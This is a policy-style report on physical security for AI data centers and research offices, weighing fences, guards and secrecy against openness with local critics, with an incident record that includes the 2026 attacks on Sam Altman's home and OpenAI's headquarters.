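# Physical security for AI data centers and the trade-off between protecting facilities and engaging critics

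## What is being protected, and who the critics are

A data center is a building or campus of computer servers with its own power, cooling and network links. Companies have run data centers for decades, mostly out of public notice, to store files, host websites and process payments. AI companies now need much larger ones to train and run their models, and both the buildings and the companies have drawn opposition. Physical security means using fences, cameras, guards and locked doors to keep intruders, thieves and saboteurs away from these sites and the people in them. Community engagement means informing, consulting, negotiating with or compensating the people a site affects. The same company has to do both, often with the same neighbors.

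### Inside an AI data center

Older data centers were single buildings of 100,000 to 300,000 square feet, usually in cities. According to *Inside a multibillion dollar AI data center* (Goldman and Rapp, 2026), an AI data center can cover hundreds or even thousands of acres and draw hundreds of megawatts of electricity, in some cases a gigawatt. In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe is constructing eight buildings for OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle, and two more next door for Microsoft. *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026) gives the combined capacity of all ten as 2.1 gigawatts.

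An AI data center contains rows of racks, closet-sized cabinets packed with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that perform AI calculations. Each GPU costs $25,000 to $40,000. An engineer at the data center operator Digital Realty valued one full rack at about $1 million during a tour reported in Axios' *What it's like inside the data centers powering the AI boom* (2026).

The racks also hold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Weights are kept in several places. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, divides the computing side of a data center into four zones: one for computation, one for storage, one that handles requests from outside, and one from which administrators run the rest. During training and use, weights are in fast memory beside the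 chips, and the storage zone holds further copies. A long training job also saves its progress at intervals in files called checkpoints.

*The Anatomy of a Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling System* (Schulz, 2026) reports that a rack of current GPUs can draw more than 200 kilowatts, while a few years ago engineers designed data centers for 5 to 10 kilowatts per rack. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, and without cooling the machines stop. Some sites use large water-filled towers, while others use rows of industrial air conditioners, which need more electricity but less water. Whether a neighbor's worry about water is well founded may therefore depend on the site.

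Power supply varies as well. The OpenAI and Oracle buildings at Abilene draw mainly on the regional grid, with a 350-megawatt gas plant on site that Oracle has called a backup, so Goldman and Rapp overgeneralize when they write that AI data centers need too much power for tapping existing grid capacity to be feasible. Many operators add diesel generators to keep the servers running through a blackout. The Axios reporter counted almost 40 of them on one building in Virginia. The generators are among the things nearby residents object to.

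Fiber-optic cables carry data in and out of a data center. In a shared building, they come together in a "meet-me room", where telecom companies connect their lines to the customers' equipment.

AI labs, the companies and institutes that develop advanced models, do their research in offices rather than in data centers, and different assets need protection there. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at the research institute RAND, examines the know-how that improves AI systems. This know-how is scattered across source code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. Weights are easier to guard in this respect because they run to terabytes, so nobody can memorize them or pass them on by word of mouth, as Grunewald and Brass Gershovich note in *Accelerating AI Data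 Center Security*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. But offices can hold weights too, since researchers still sometimes keep them on their laptops, according to a speaker in FAR.AI's talk *Security*.

Research offices also have more people passing through them than data centers do. The US Chamber of Commerce estimates that a typical data center supports fewer than 200 local jobs, and an operator can keep almost everyone else out. In a research office, colleagues need to talk to each other, and job candidates, visitors and deliveries arrive all day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that protecting know-how against the most capable states could require isolated facilities and limits on travel, remote work and communication, all of which would slow research.

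### Who is responsible for security

Some AI companies own the data centers they use. Others rent them, in which case the owner, the operator (the company that runs the site) and the tenant may be different firms. According to Sacra's *Unmentioned Stargate partner*, Crusoe builds and co-owns the Abilene campus and leases it to Oracle, which operates it and rents the computing power to OpenAI.

Fewer companies are involved at a campus in Hawesville, Kentucky. The developer TeraWulf expects to own and operate it, and Anthropic has signed a 20-year lease worth about $19 billion, according to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*. The *TeraWulf Energy Plan Attachments*, filed with the state's utility regulator, puts TeraWulf's spending on buildings and site works at $3.5 to $4 billion and Anthropic's spending on servers and other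 computing equipment at about $10 billion. About 95 TeraWulf employees will work there alongside Anthropic's own. TeraWulf will therefore control access to the site, while Anthropic will own the more expensive part of what is inside.

A data center's landlord and tenant can even be rivals. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX's xAI division, a direct competitor, as an analyst notes in PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026). A tenant in that position has to consider threats from the landlord's staff as well as from strangers.

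Usually, the operator secures the facility and the customer secures what it puts inside. According to CoreSite's *How colocation supports compliance in hybrid IT*, the customer is responsible for "its racks, servers and everything on them". The division depends on the contract. Under Equinix's *Shared Responsibility Model*, Equinix takes on more duties as the customer buys more services. *Data centre security* (2023), from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), rates how much control a customer keeps under each arrangement. The table gives some of its ratings.

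| What the customer controls | Owns the site | Own machines in a shared site | Provider runs the machines | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Power, cooling and other building services | High | None | None | None |
| Who enters the data center | High | Medium | None | None |
| Who reaches the equipment | High | Medium | None | None |
| Staffing | High | Low | None | None |
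| Security requirements | High | Medium | Low | Medium |

The agencies had ordinary businesses in mind, and a tenant that signs a $19 billion lease can presumably negotiate stricter terms than a firm with three racks. But only the owner-occupier scores above "none" for building services, the systems whose failure stops everything else.

Responsibility is least clear in the data hall, the room that holds the racks. NPSA's *Data Centre Security* leaflet for owners makes the operator responsible for the hall's security. The companion leaflet for customers, of the same title, makes customers responsible for limiting who can reach their networking equipment, however secure the building is. These duties are compatible, but each firm may assume the other is handling security. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich say the most urgent weaknesses to fix include those that several vendors share responsibility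 for defending.

American regulation does little to settle what is being protected. Security requirements have come largely from the data centers' owners, and as of April 2026 the Trump administration had given no sign of wanting rules specific to data centers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). The NIST draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the perimeter, the building, power, cooling and personnel to a separate effort.

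### Three harms, and the layers against them

Computer security conventionally aims to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, and IBM's *What is data center security?* follows that convention, which does not cover people's safety. Physical security has to start with people's safety, so there are three harms to prevent: injury to people, interruption of service, and theft or tampering.

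People at risk of injury include guards, technicians, construction crews, office staff, visitors and protesters at the gate. Others are at risk far from any site. In April 2026, someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had backed a data center.

Data centers can fail without being attacked. In March 2021, a fire at the French company OVHcloud destroyed one of the four data centers on its Strasbourg campus, damaged another, and took many websites offline. Guo and Tomlinson describe AI sites so dense with hardware that parts fail daily, sometimes hourly, and where one failed machine can halt a training run of several weeks. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls continuous computing a national security priority because federal agencies and the military are building AI into their work.

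Theft mainly means copying weights, training data or know-how. Tampering means altering them, for instance by adding corrupted examples to training data so that the finished model misbehaves. Measures against one harm can worsen another. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) notes that checkpoints let a company resume an interrupted training run, but each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. In its 2022 leaflet for owners, NPSA judged that attacks meant to disrupt service were less likely than attacks on data, but that their effects could spread widely. The leaflet predates both organized opposition to AI data centers and the March 2026 drone strikes on Amazon's sites in the Middle East.

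The standard answer to all three harms is layered defense, a series of barriers and checks arranged so that one failure does not expose the servers. A visitor might pass a fence, a gatehouse, a lobby, the door of the data hall and finally a lock on the rack. NPSA's *Protecting your physical perimeter and buildings* bases the arrangement of the layers on the type of attacker. Against force, the layers should deter attackers by looking well defended, detect an attack early, and delay the attackers until help arrives. Delay only helps once an attack has been detected, so an unwatched fence adds little protection. Against stealth, such as espionage, NPSA advises placing barriers, access controls and detection as close as possible to what might be stolen. This also helps against insiders, meaning employees, contractors or vendors who misuse legitimate access. The number of layers a site needs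 depends on whom it must stop. RAND's scale for protecting weights has five levels, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) offers a design for the highest, Security Level 5.

### Who the critics are

In this report, critics are people who lawfully oppose a facility, a company or the development of AI. People who use or threaten violence are attackers, whatever their cause. Critics want different things, so an offer that satisfies one group may not matter to another.

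Residents mostly object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise and the loss of land. They also doubt that the economic benefits are worth it, because construction can employ thousands for months but few jobs remain afterwards. Local opposition can stop a project, as in December 2025, when a city council in Arizona unanimously rejected a $2 billion data center after nearly 300 residents came to protest (Control Risks, *Why social license is now a strategic risk for data centers*). But in Saline Township, Michigan, where officials voted against a project backed by OpenAI and Oracle, the developers sued the town of 3,000 and a settlement let construction go ahead. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, infer that opposition works best against early, speculative proposals and poorly against advanced, well-funded ones.

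Campaigners who want to slow or stop data center construction, or AI itself, are harder to satisfy with changes to a single site. In January 2026 more than 230 American groups urged Congress to halt data center construction until tight regulation was in place. Weinschenk (2026), in *Project approval will hinge on local benefit guarantees*, sees a national movement with "little interest in negotiation". That slightly overstates the demand, which included a condition for lifting the halt, although no single developer could meet it. The campaigners also have different reasons. Food & Water Watch, which has led the national opposition, campaigns against the data centers themselves, while others fear what AI will do to jobs, public information or human survival.

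Three further groups bring concerns of their own:

- Labor groups may worry that AI will replace their members, while construction unions have reason to want the building work.
- Civil-liberties groups object to how decisions come about. John (2026), in *Your Questions Answered*, writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, accuses technology companies of using secret non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts that bar officials from revealing a project's details, to force facilities on communities without their consent.
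- Anti-military groups object to a customer. They want companies to stop supplying AI or computing power to armed forces, and no limit on noise or water will answer that.

One person can belong to several of these groups. Schneier and Sanders suggest that for some people, fighting a data center feels like the only tangible way to express anger about AI. Control Risks, a security consultancy, similarly says that AI labs have few premises in most of the world, whereas data centers are widespread and easy to find. People who talk only about water at a public meeting with a company may therefore have other reasons for being there.

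### What security and engagement compete for

Protecting a data center and engaging its critics conflict less over money than over what information to release, whom to admit and which critics to treat as threats. The Hawesville project, whose buildings and equipment will cost around $14 billion, can afford both a fence and a community liaison office. Secrecy, closed gates and suspicion may make a site safer but lose the company the trust its permits depend on. Openness may win that trust but also help somebody plan an attack. An operator has to judge how far it can go in either direction before it loses more than it gains.

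*Data Centre Security*, the British guidance for owners from CPNI (now NPSA) and NCSC, advises developers to talk to planning officials early so that sensitive details do not appear on public planning portals or come out in consultations. Residents also rely on those portals and consultations to find out what is going to be built near them. NPSA recommends NDAs for showing a site's defenses to a prospective customer, while John objects to their use to hide a whole project from voters. A detailed site plan would interest both residents and intruders, but much of the information each group wants is different. Residents ask about things like water use and tax terms, which are of little use to an intruder, and they have little interest in guard schedules.

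Keeping strangers out of data centers conflicts with letting people see the facilities for themselves. Some companies refused to give an Axios reporter a tour, and others demanded an NDA. After visiting Digital Realty, the reporter concluded that companies can show how these facilities work without revealing proprietary information. The evidence for this is narrow, since the reporter saw a test hall built partly to receive visitors and a campus still under construction. But the visit suggests one compromise, which is to show visitors a separate space and keep the working halls closed.

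Classification means deciding who is a critic and who may be an attacker. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reports both threats against local officials and arrests of residents at public meetings. A resident whom police remove from a hearing has not necessarily threatened anyone, but the two groups are easy to confuse. The British guidance, for example, recommends training staff to deal with "criminal activity, unlawful protest, and terrorism", where only the word "unlawful" excludes legitimate protest. A company that treats critics as threats gives them a new grievance, but it may miss a warning if it mistakes a threat for criticism.

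Security and engagement can also support each other. The British guidance asks security managers to work with communications staff on deterrence, so that measures put off attackers without putting off employees and visitors. Brandy Byrd Chapman, who works for the fence manufacturer Ameristar, goes further in Bisnow's *For Data Centers, Community Engagement Is A Vital Physical Security Tool*, an article her employer sponsored. She argues that when developers seem not to communicate, opposition grows and so does the threat to the site, and she advises setting aside space for protesters while the site is still being designed. She offers no incident data. Testing her claim would require a record of who has attacked AI companies and their sites, and why.

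## Assessing the threat from recorded incidents

An operator has to decide whom a site needs protection from before choosing fences or guards. It can build a record of past incidents from court papers, police statements and news reports. Each entry should give the target, attacker, harm and motive, along with the evidence for the motive, because a guilty plea is much better evidence than a note left on a doorstep.

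| Incident | Target | Attacker | Harm | Motive | Basis for the motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashburn, Virginia, 2021 | Operating data center | One man, convicted | None; the FBI intervened | Anger at the US government | Proven: guilty plea and recorded conversations |
| Indianapolis, April 6, 2026 | Local official's home | Unidentified | 13 shots, no injuries | Opposition to a data center | Inferred from a note |
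| San Francisco, April 10, 2026 | Executive's home | One man, charged | Fire on a gate, no injuries | Opposition to AI | Alleged; the defense cites psychosis |
| San Francisco, April 10, 2026 | AI company's office | The same man | Blows to the doors, threats, no injuries | Opposition to AI | Alleged; the defense cites psychosis |
| Saline Township, Michigan, May 2026 | Local officials | Not named | Death threats; the treasurer resigned | Dispute over a data center | The treasurer's account |
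| Netherlands, July 2026 | Operating data center | Extinction Rebellion activists | Chemicals thrown at the site | Power of the very wealthy, electricity use | The group's own statement |
| Loudoun County, Virginia, July 2026 | Construction site | Three men, charged | Loss of about $100,000 of copper wire | Probably money | Inferred from the goods |
| Montreal, September 2026 | AI research institute | Vandals | Vandalism | Unclassified | None |

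Ashburn is the only entry whose motive is based on a criminal conviction, and that motive had little to do with AI. The Montreal entry concerns Mila, an academic AI institute, so an operator that tracked only companies and data centers would miss it. Vandalism alone does not establish a motive, so the motive for the Montreal entry should stay unclassified unless a court finding or an authentic claim of responsibility establishes it.

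### The attacks on Sam Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters

The best-documented case is a pair of attacks in San Francisco on April 10, 2026. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, of trying to kill OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He has pleaded not guilty, so the account below is the prosecution's unless otherwise noted.

According to *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement, Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighboring houses that Altman owns at about 3:37 a.m., starting a fire on top of a driveway gate, and then fled. Security staff put out the fire, SFist (2026) reported.

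At around 5:00 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and struck the glass doors with a chair. Guards approached him while he was holding kerosene. They told investigators he had said he was there to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *TEXAS MAN CHARGED WITH TWO COUNTS OF ATTEMPTED MURDER* (2026), security stopped him from breaking in. The police then arrested him and recovered incendiary devices, the kerosene, a lighter and a document.

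The gate and the guards limited the harm at both places, but nothing stopped the first attack. The cameras helped mainly afterwards, when investigators compared footage from the two locations and concluded that the same man appeared in both. The complaint leaves open whether anyone at the house warned the headquarters during the 80 minutes or so between the attacks. A company whose executive has just been attacked at home should assume its offices may be next, and needs a way to alert the guards there at any hour. Guards need protection too, since one of the two attempted murder charges concerns a guard at the house, according to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

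The document had three parts. The first, "Your Last Warning", stated that its author had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed names and addresses of apparent AI executives, board members and investors. The second discussed "our impending extinction" by AI, and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. Moreno-Gama also appears to have emailed a version to people at his former college that day. The list covered several companies, so an attack on one of them was also evidence of a threat to the others.

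Prosecutors say the suspect prepared for weeks, including by renting a car and acquiring a gun. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that two days after the attacks, a housekeeper found a firearm in a hotel room registered to him. Police also looked for a young woman who had phoned the hotel to request a late checkout for him. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, so for now the attacks should be recorded as the work of one person.

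The state charges, eight counts for the attack on the home and three for the headquarters, carry sentences from 19 years to life. Two federal charges carry up to 20 years for attempted destruction of property by means of explosives and up to 10 years for possession of an unregistered firearm. The firearm charge is based on the incendiary device, which federal law counts as a firearm, and the complaint does not mention the gun in the hotel.

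The defense disputes the seriousness of the attack and the reason for it. The suspect's public defender called it "a property crime at best" and said he had been in an acute mental health crisis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). At a bail hearing in May, she said he had no criminal history and had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February. Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill but kept him in custody, citing the violence and the lengthy planning, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*.

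On July 8, the court heard that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which replaces ordinary prosecution with treatment. His lawyers had earlier sought diversion but said they were not pursuing it for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19 to determine whether there is enough evidence for a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). As of the July hearing, neither the state nor the federal case had gone to trial.

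The label "terrorism" also needs care. The Associated Press quoted the US attorney, Craig Missakian, as saying that authorities "will treat this as an act of domestic terrorism". *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), a written statement from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, made that conditional on evidence that the defendant had meant to change public policy or coerce officials. The document the defendant wrote is strong evidence of what he believed, but the courts have yet to decide how far illness explains what he did.

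### The dispute over who was to blame

Some supporters of the AI industry blamed its critics. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, wrote that "doomers" (people who warn that AI could destroy humanity) should look at "what they have helped incite". San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Others replied that AI executives had themselves warned of disaster and mass unemployment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*.

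Altman was more conciliatory than Krishnan. In a blog post hours after the attack on his home, he wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He also published a photo of his husband and child, hoping to dissuade the next attacker. But he suggested that a critical profile of him in The New Yorker that week might have contributed to the attack.

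Groups that warn about AI's dangers condemned the violence. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, said the suspect had played no role in the organization. He had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted roughly 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though PauseAI said one was flagged as "ambiguous".

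A single case cannot settle Krishnan's accusation, which is a claim about cause. The document repeats the argument that AI threatens human survival, which is some evidence for him. But many people have heard that argument, including from AI executives, and only one of them is accused of this attack. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, took a more useful position. He did not think it appropriate to blame the AI safety community, but said that arguments about such high stakes can be misread as justifying extreme action, so preventing radicalization needs continuing work. That advice holds whether or not rhetoric influenced the accused man.

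An operator should not treat belief in extinction risk as a sign of danger, because many peaceful campaigners and some of the industry's own leaders hold that belief.

### Threats to local officials

Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city-county councilor who had backed a data center in his district. Gibson's child was at home, and a note under the doormat read "No Data Centers". According to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026), opposition to data centers in the county had been widespread, but this was the first time it had turned violent. Gibson said he still supported the project.

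Police called the shooting "an isolated, targeted incident" and had not identified a suspect, CBS News reported at the time, and the FBI was assisting them. Given the note, opposition to the data center is the most likely motive, but police did not announce one, and nobody can test the inference without a suspect. Protect Martindale Brightwood, the neighborhood group formed to fight the project, condemned the violence and asked everyone to stay focused on "respectful engagement", according to Mirror Indy (2026). It would be a mistake to count the group as part of the threat because it shares the note's demand.

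In Saline Township, Michigan, treasurer Jennifer Zink resigned in May 2026, citing death threats over the data center that OpenAI and Oracle are backing there. One message wished that board members would die of Lyme disease, according to Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026), a Newsweek report. The message expressed a wish rather than a plan, but it helped drive an official from office. The board had originally voted against the project, so officials can face threats even after voting the way opponents wanted.

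The Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton University group that tracks political violence, had counted at least six cases of threats or harassment over AI policies or data centers in the year to April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Hiller (2026) reported more than 2,000 incidents in the group's full dataset of threats and harassment. The figures cover different periods, so they do not give an exact share, but AI accounts for a small part of the hostility that local officials face. An official who receives a threat may also have enemies for reasons unrelated to the data center.

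Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies political violence at the Royal Military College of Canada, told Newsweek that violence moves toward softer targets as executives hire guards and companies close off their campuses. He noted that local officials have public home addresses and no security detail. These officials are clearly exposed, but it is harder to show from these cases that violence has shifted toward them, because the attack on the unprotected official came before the attack on the guarded executive.

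### Attacks on data centers and building sites

There are few publicly confirmed cases of sabotage or arson at data centers or their construction sites. The true number may be higher, because operators have little reason to publicize minor damage and English-language reporting misses some incidents in non-English-speaking countries.

The clearest plot against an operating data center predates the current opposition to AI. In 2021 Seth Pendley, a Texas man, tried to buy explosives to destroy an Amazon data center in Ashburn, Virginia. According to the US Justice Department, he hoped to disable much of the internet and hurt what he saw as a ruling "oligarchy". After a member of the public reported his posts on a militia forum to the FBI, an undercover FBI employee offered him the explosives. Pendley pleaded guilty and was sentenced to ten years in prison. The tip and the undercover operation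 stopped him before the site's own defenses were tested.

In July 2026, members of the environmental group Extinction Rebellion threw balloons containing chemicals at a Microsoft data center in the Netherlands, according to The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026). The group cited electricity use and the undemocratic power of the very wealthy. The incident counts as a deliberate physical act against a working data center, but it did not resemble the destruction Pendley intended.

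Construction sites also attract ordinary thieves. *Three Men Arrested For Stealing Copper Wire From Virginia Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that police in Loudoun County stopped a rental truck carrying about $100,000 of copper wire the day after a burglary at a data center construction site. Such thefts need no political motive, since copper is easy to sell, so an assessment limited to opponents of AI would miss them. The March 2026 drone strikes on Amazon's sites in the Middle East are a military threat and require separate planning.

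Some plotters cite data centers as a grievance without targeting them. In June 2026 authorities arrested five people over an alleged plan to attack a mixed martial arts event at the White House with explosive drones and guns. The group's grievances included data centers' water use, government corruption and the handling of the Jeffrey Epstein files. Because the target was the event and the people at it, the case is some evidence of how far anger over data centers has spread but very little evidence of danger to the buildings. As at Ashburn, a tip came first, in this case from a suspect's mother, who called the police.

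### Online threats and false counts

People often mistakenly count threatening talk as attacks. The Soufan Center, which studies extremism, monitored posts about data centers, mainly on X and Reddit, from July 2025 to July 2026. It found hundreds of posts and comments with threatening language, a small fraction of all the opposition it saw. Many used words like "fire" or "arson" about "a data center" without naming a place or person. After the Indianapolis shooting, Heatmap found that some of the most popular replies to its reporter's post on X cheered the attacker on, which is ugly but is not another attack.

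Adding such posts to the incident table would inflate it and could mislead operators about likely targets. Most of the direct violent threats in The Soufan Center's data concerned infrastructure, whereas the most serious attacks of April 2026 were on people's homes. An operator that counted posts might spend everything on the perimeter and leave its executives and staff exposed. A post that names a person, place or time is still a lead that investigators need to follow up promptly.

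News reports can also make one attack look like two. Early on April 12, two days after the firebombing, guards at Altman's home heard a gunshot from a passing car, and a camera recorded its license plate. Police traced the car and arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge of a gun. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News (2026) that the incident had no connection to Altman. Yet *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the home "was attacked twice in three days", while also noting that it was unclear whether the pair had targeted him. Unless new evidence shows that Altman was the target, the shot belongs in a log of security events near the house rather than in a count of attacks on AI executives.

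As Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* notes, the two attacks in April do not establish a unified movement. For comparison, hundreds of local opposition groups were active in 42 US states by the end of 2025, according to a count by the research firm Data Center Watch that The Soufan Center quoted in a May briefing.

### What a quiet record can prove

A few years without an attack do not prove that an operator's sites are safe. Suppose an operator has run ten sites for three years without an attack, for a total of 30 site-years. If attacks happen independently at an average rate of *r* per site per year, the chance of seeing none in that time is e^(−30*r*). At a rate of 0.1, or one attack per site every ten years, that chance is still about 5 percent. By the usual 95 percent standard, the operator can rule out only rates higher than one attack per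 site per decade.

After *n* site-years without an incident, the highest annual rate compatible with the record is about 3/*n*. To show that the annual risk at a site is below one in a thousand, an operator would need about 3,000 site-years without an incident, which a single company may take decades to accumulate.

Even that calculation assumes the rate stays constant. The Soufan Center saw a surge of online opposition in April 2026, after which the usual volume of posts stayed higher than before. Although posts are not attacks, a change in mood on that scale is a reason to give less weight to the quiet years before it. A company can partly make up for a short history by looking at other industries. WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026), a notice from a security group for water utilities, describes a study of 50 years of extremist attacks and plots against US critical infrastructure. A record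 that long covers rare events better, though power stations and waterworks may attract different attackers than data centers do.

Incident records are weakest on espionage because a spy who copies model weights tries to leave no trace. The absence of reported thefts is therefore poor evidence that nobody has stolen anything.

### Rating one site

Security managers commonly rate each type of attack by likelihood and consequence. In an invented example, a campus outside a small town has one building that runs AI models for a tenant and two more under construction. The county board approved the project by one vote, some residents are suing, and thieves have taken cable from the site twice in the past year.

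In this example, a low likelihood means less than a 1 in 100 chance in the coming year, medium means up to 1 in 10, and high means more than 1 in 10. A low consequence is limited to financial loss and repairs. A medium one causes someone to leave their job, causes a minor injury or stops work for up to a week. A high one could kill someone, stop service for more than a week or give a rival the model.

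| Event | Likelihood | Consequence | Reason for the likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of building materials | High | Low | Two thefts in the past year |
| Vandalism at the gate or site office | Medium | Low | A live local dispute |
| Threats against county officials | High | Medium | Narrow vote; threats in Saline Township during a similar dispute |
| Shooting or arson at an official's or manager's home | Low | High | Rare, but it happened in Indianapolis and San Francisco |
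| Arson in the unfinished buildings | Low to medium | High | Few known cases, but online threats favor infrastructure |
| Bombing of the running building | Low | High | One foiled plot, in 2021 |
| Theft of model weights | Unknown | High | Reported incidents are a poor guide |

The low ratings are based on the industry as a whole because the site's own history is too short to justify them. The United States has thousands of data centers, so even a handful of serious attacks a year would put the average site's annual risk well below 1 in 100. The table gives a range for arson because this site, a half-built campus in the middle of a lawsuit, is not average. The table omits lawful protest because critics at the gate are not attackers, although a large crowd still requires planning.

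It is safer to keep the likelihood and severity ratings separate than to convert them to numbers and multiply them, as some managers do. If low is 1 and high is 3, stolen cable and a shooting at someone's home both score 3, which wrongly treats them as equally important. Frequent, cheap losses justify routine spending up to roughly what they cost, while anything that could kill someone needs a plan even if it is unlikely. For example, the operator cannot guard a county official's house, but it can pass on any threat it receives and ask the police before a vote whether officials need protection.

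The ratings also need a date and a list of events that would prompt a review. At this site, those events would include a ruling in the lawsuit, the next board vote, a new tenant moving in and an attack on another AI company, especially if the attacker was carrying a list of names.

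## Fences, cameras and patrols

The outer protection of a data center covers the area between the public road and the walls of the building. Judging by the ratings for the invented campus, it mainly has to deal with thieves, vandals and possibly an arsonist, none of whom is authorized to be on the site. Fences and barriers stop a few of these intruders, but more often they slow them down while sensors and cameras alert a guard.

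### Google's six layers

Google's *Protecting the world’s data with industry-leading security* divides the company's protection into six layers:

1. Property boundary: signs and fencing.
2. Secure perimeter: an anti-climb fence, a vehicle crash barrier, overlapping thermal cameras and guard patrols at all hours.
3. Building access: checkpoints, ID badges and iris scans.
4. Security operations center: the control room where staff monitor the site.
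5. Data center floor: the server rooms, which few employees may enter.
6. Crusher room: where staff destroy old storage devices.

A visitor would meet the layers roughly in that order, except that the control room serves all the others. Permission to enter one layer does not extend to the next. According to *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center* (Wong, 2020), someone with access to the second layer cannot enter the third. A contractor could therefore repair the fence without being able to enter the building.

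Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, describes its outer protection in *Perimeter Layer*, and Microsoft describes its own in its compliance documents. The three companies have much in common.

| | Google | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | Anti-climb | At some locations | Tall, steel and concrete, around the whole site |
| Vehicles | Crash barrier | Staffed gates | Bollards, one main access point |
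| Seeing intruders | Thermal and ordinary cameras | Video cameras | Cameras, lighting at all hours |
| Sensors | Lasers | Intrusion detection, type not given | Door alarms |
| Guards | Patrols at all hours | Officers at gates | Patrols and officers at entrances |
| Control room | On site | Centers around the world that support local staff | On site, always staffed |

AWS says its measures depend on the location, so a particular AWS site may not have a fence. A company may also have measures that the table doesn't show. ServeTheHome, a technology site, had heard from industry sources that AWS used a setup similar to Google's but said less about it.

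None of these descriptions gives the number of guards or their response times, so outsiders can tell what kinds of protection a company has but not how well that protection works. Audits offer somewhat better evidence. AWS's *Data Center Controls* explains that outside auditors may review camera footage, observe entrances and test electronic locks.

Google also rents space in other companies' data centers, where Google Cloud runs its own cameras, metal detectors and biometric checks on top of the landlord's. A tenant can duplicate the inner checks this way, but it mostly has to rely on the landlord's fence around the campus.

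### The site and its distance from the road

AWS assesses the risk of floods, extreme weather and earthquakes before choosing a location. It does not mention crime or local opposition in its public account of site selection, but the incidents in Indianapolis and Saline Township are reasons to assess those risks too.

Setback, also called stand-off distance, is the space between a building and the nearest place a stranger can reach. It reduces the damage from a fire or a vehicle at the boundary and gives guards more time to react. Brian Higgins, a former police officer interviewed in Sheprak's *Vulnerabilities Loom for Data Center Security*, warns that buildings on cramped sites may lack this buffer. Setback needs no staff and little upkeep, but it takes land, and an operator can rarely add it after construction. It does little to protect equipment outside the building, such as transformers.

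An operator also has to decide how conspicuous its buildings should be. Microsoft deliberately makes its buildings nondescript and generally does not publicize their locations. This can work for a windowless building the size of a warehouse, but not for a campus of several hundred acres that has been through public hearings, so large AI sites have to depend more on looking well defended.

### Signs, fences and the gate

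Signs are among the cheapest measures. They turn back people who are lost or curious and make it harder for a trespasser to claim ignorance, but they do not stop anyone determined to get in. British guidance from CPNI suggests using directions and safety warnings to keep people away from critical areas. Signs that name the contents of every building help delivery drivers, but they would help an intruder just as much.

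An anti-climb fence typically has openings too small for fingers and toes. It keeps out casual trespassers and prevents accidental entry, but it only briefly delays a determined intruder. It also does not block routes beneath it or through the building's services. NPSA's *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* recommends grilles on any vent or duct large enough for a person, and locks and monitoring for the covers of underground cable chambers, which it describes as often overlooked.

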